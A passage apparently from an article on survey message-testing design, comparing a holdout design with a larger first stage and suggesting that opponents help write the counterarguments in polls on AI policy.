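| First stage | 500 people in each of six groups | 250 people in each of six groups |
| Second stage | None | 750 see the winner, 750 are a new control group |
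| Margin of error for the winner's effect | About 6 points, plus a bias in its favour | About 5 points, without that bias |

The holdout gives a fairer and slightly more precise estimate of the winner's effect. But it leaves a smaller, less precise first stage, so the sponsor is more likely to pick the second-best message by mistake. The holdout is worth using if a group wants to publish a claim about how well its message works, but a group that only wants to choose an advertisement may reasonably prefer a larger first stage.

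Agreeing the wording with an opponent takes little more than a few emails, as the AI Policy Institute's joint poll with Dean Ball showed. In a message test, the opponent could write the counterargument. Engagious could have asked an industry group to write the script in favour of AI. If the warning still worked against that script, the result would be much more impressive.
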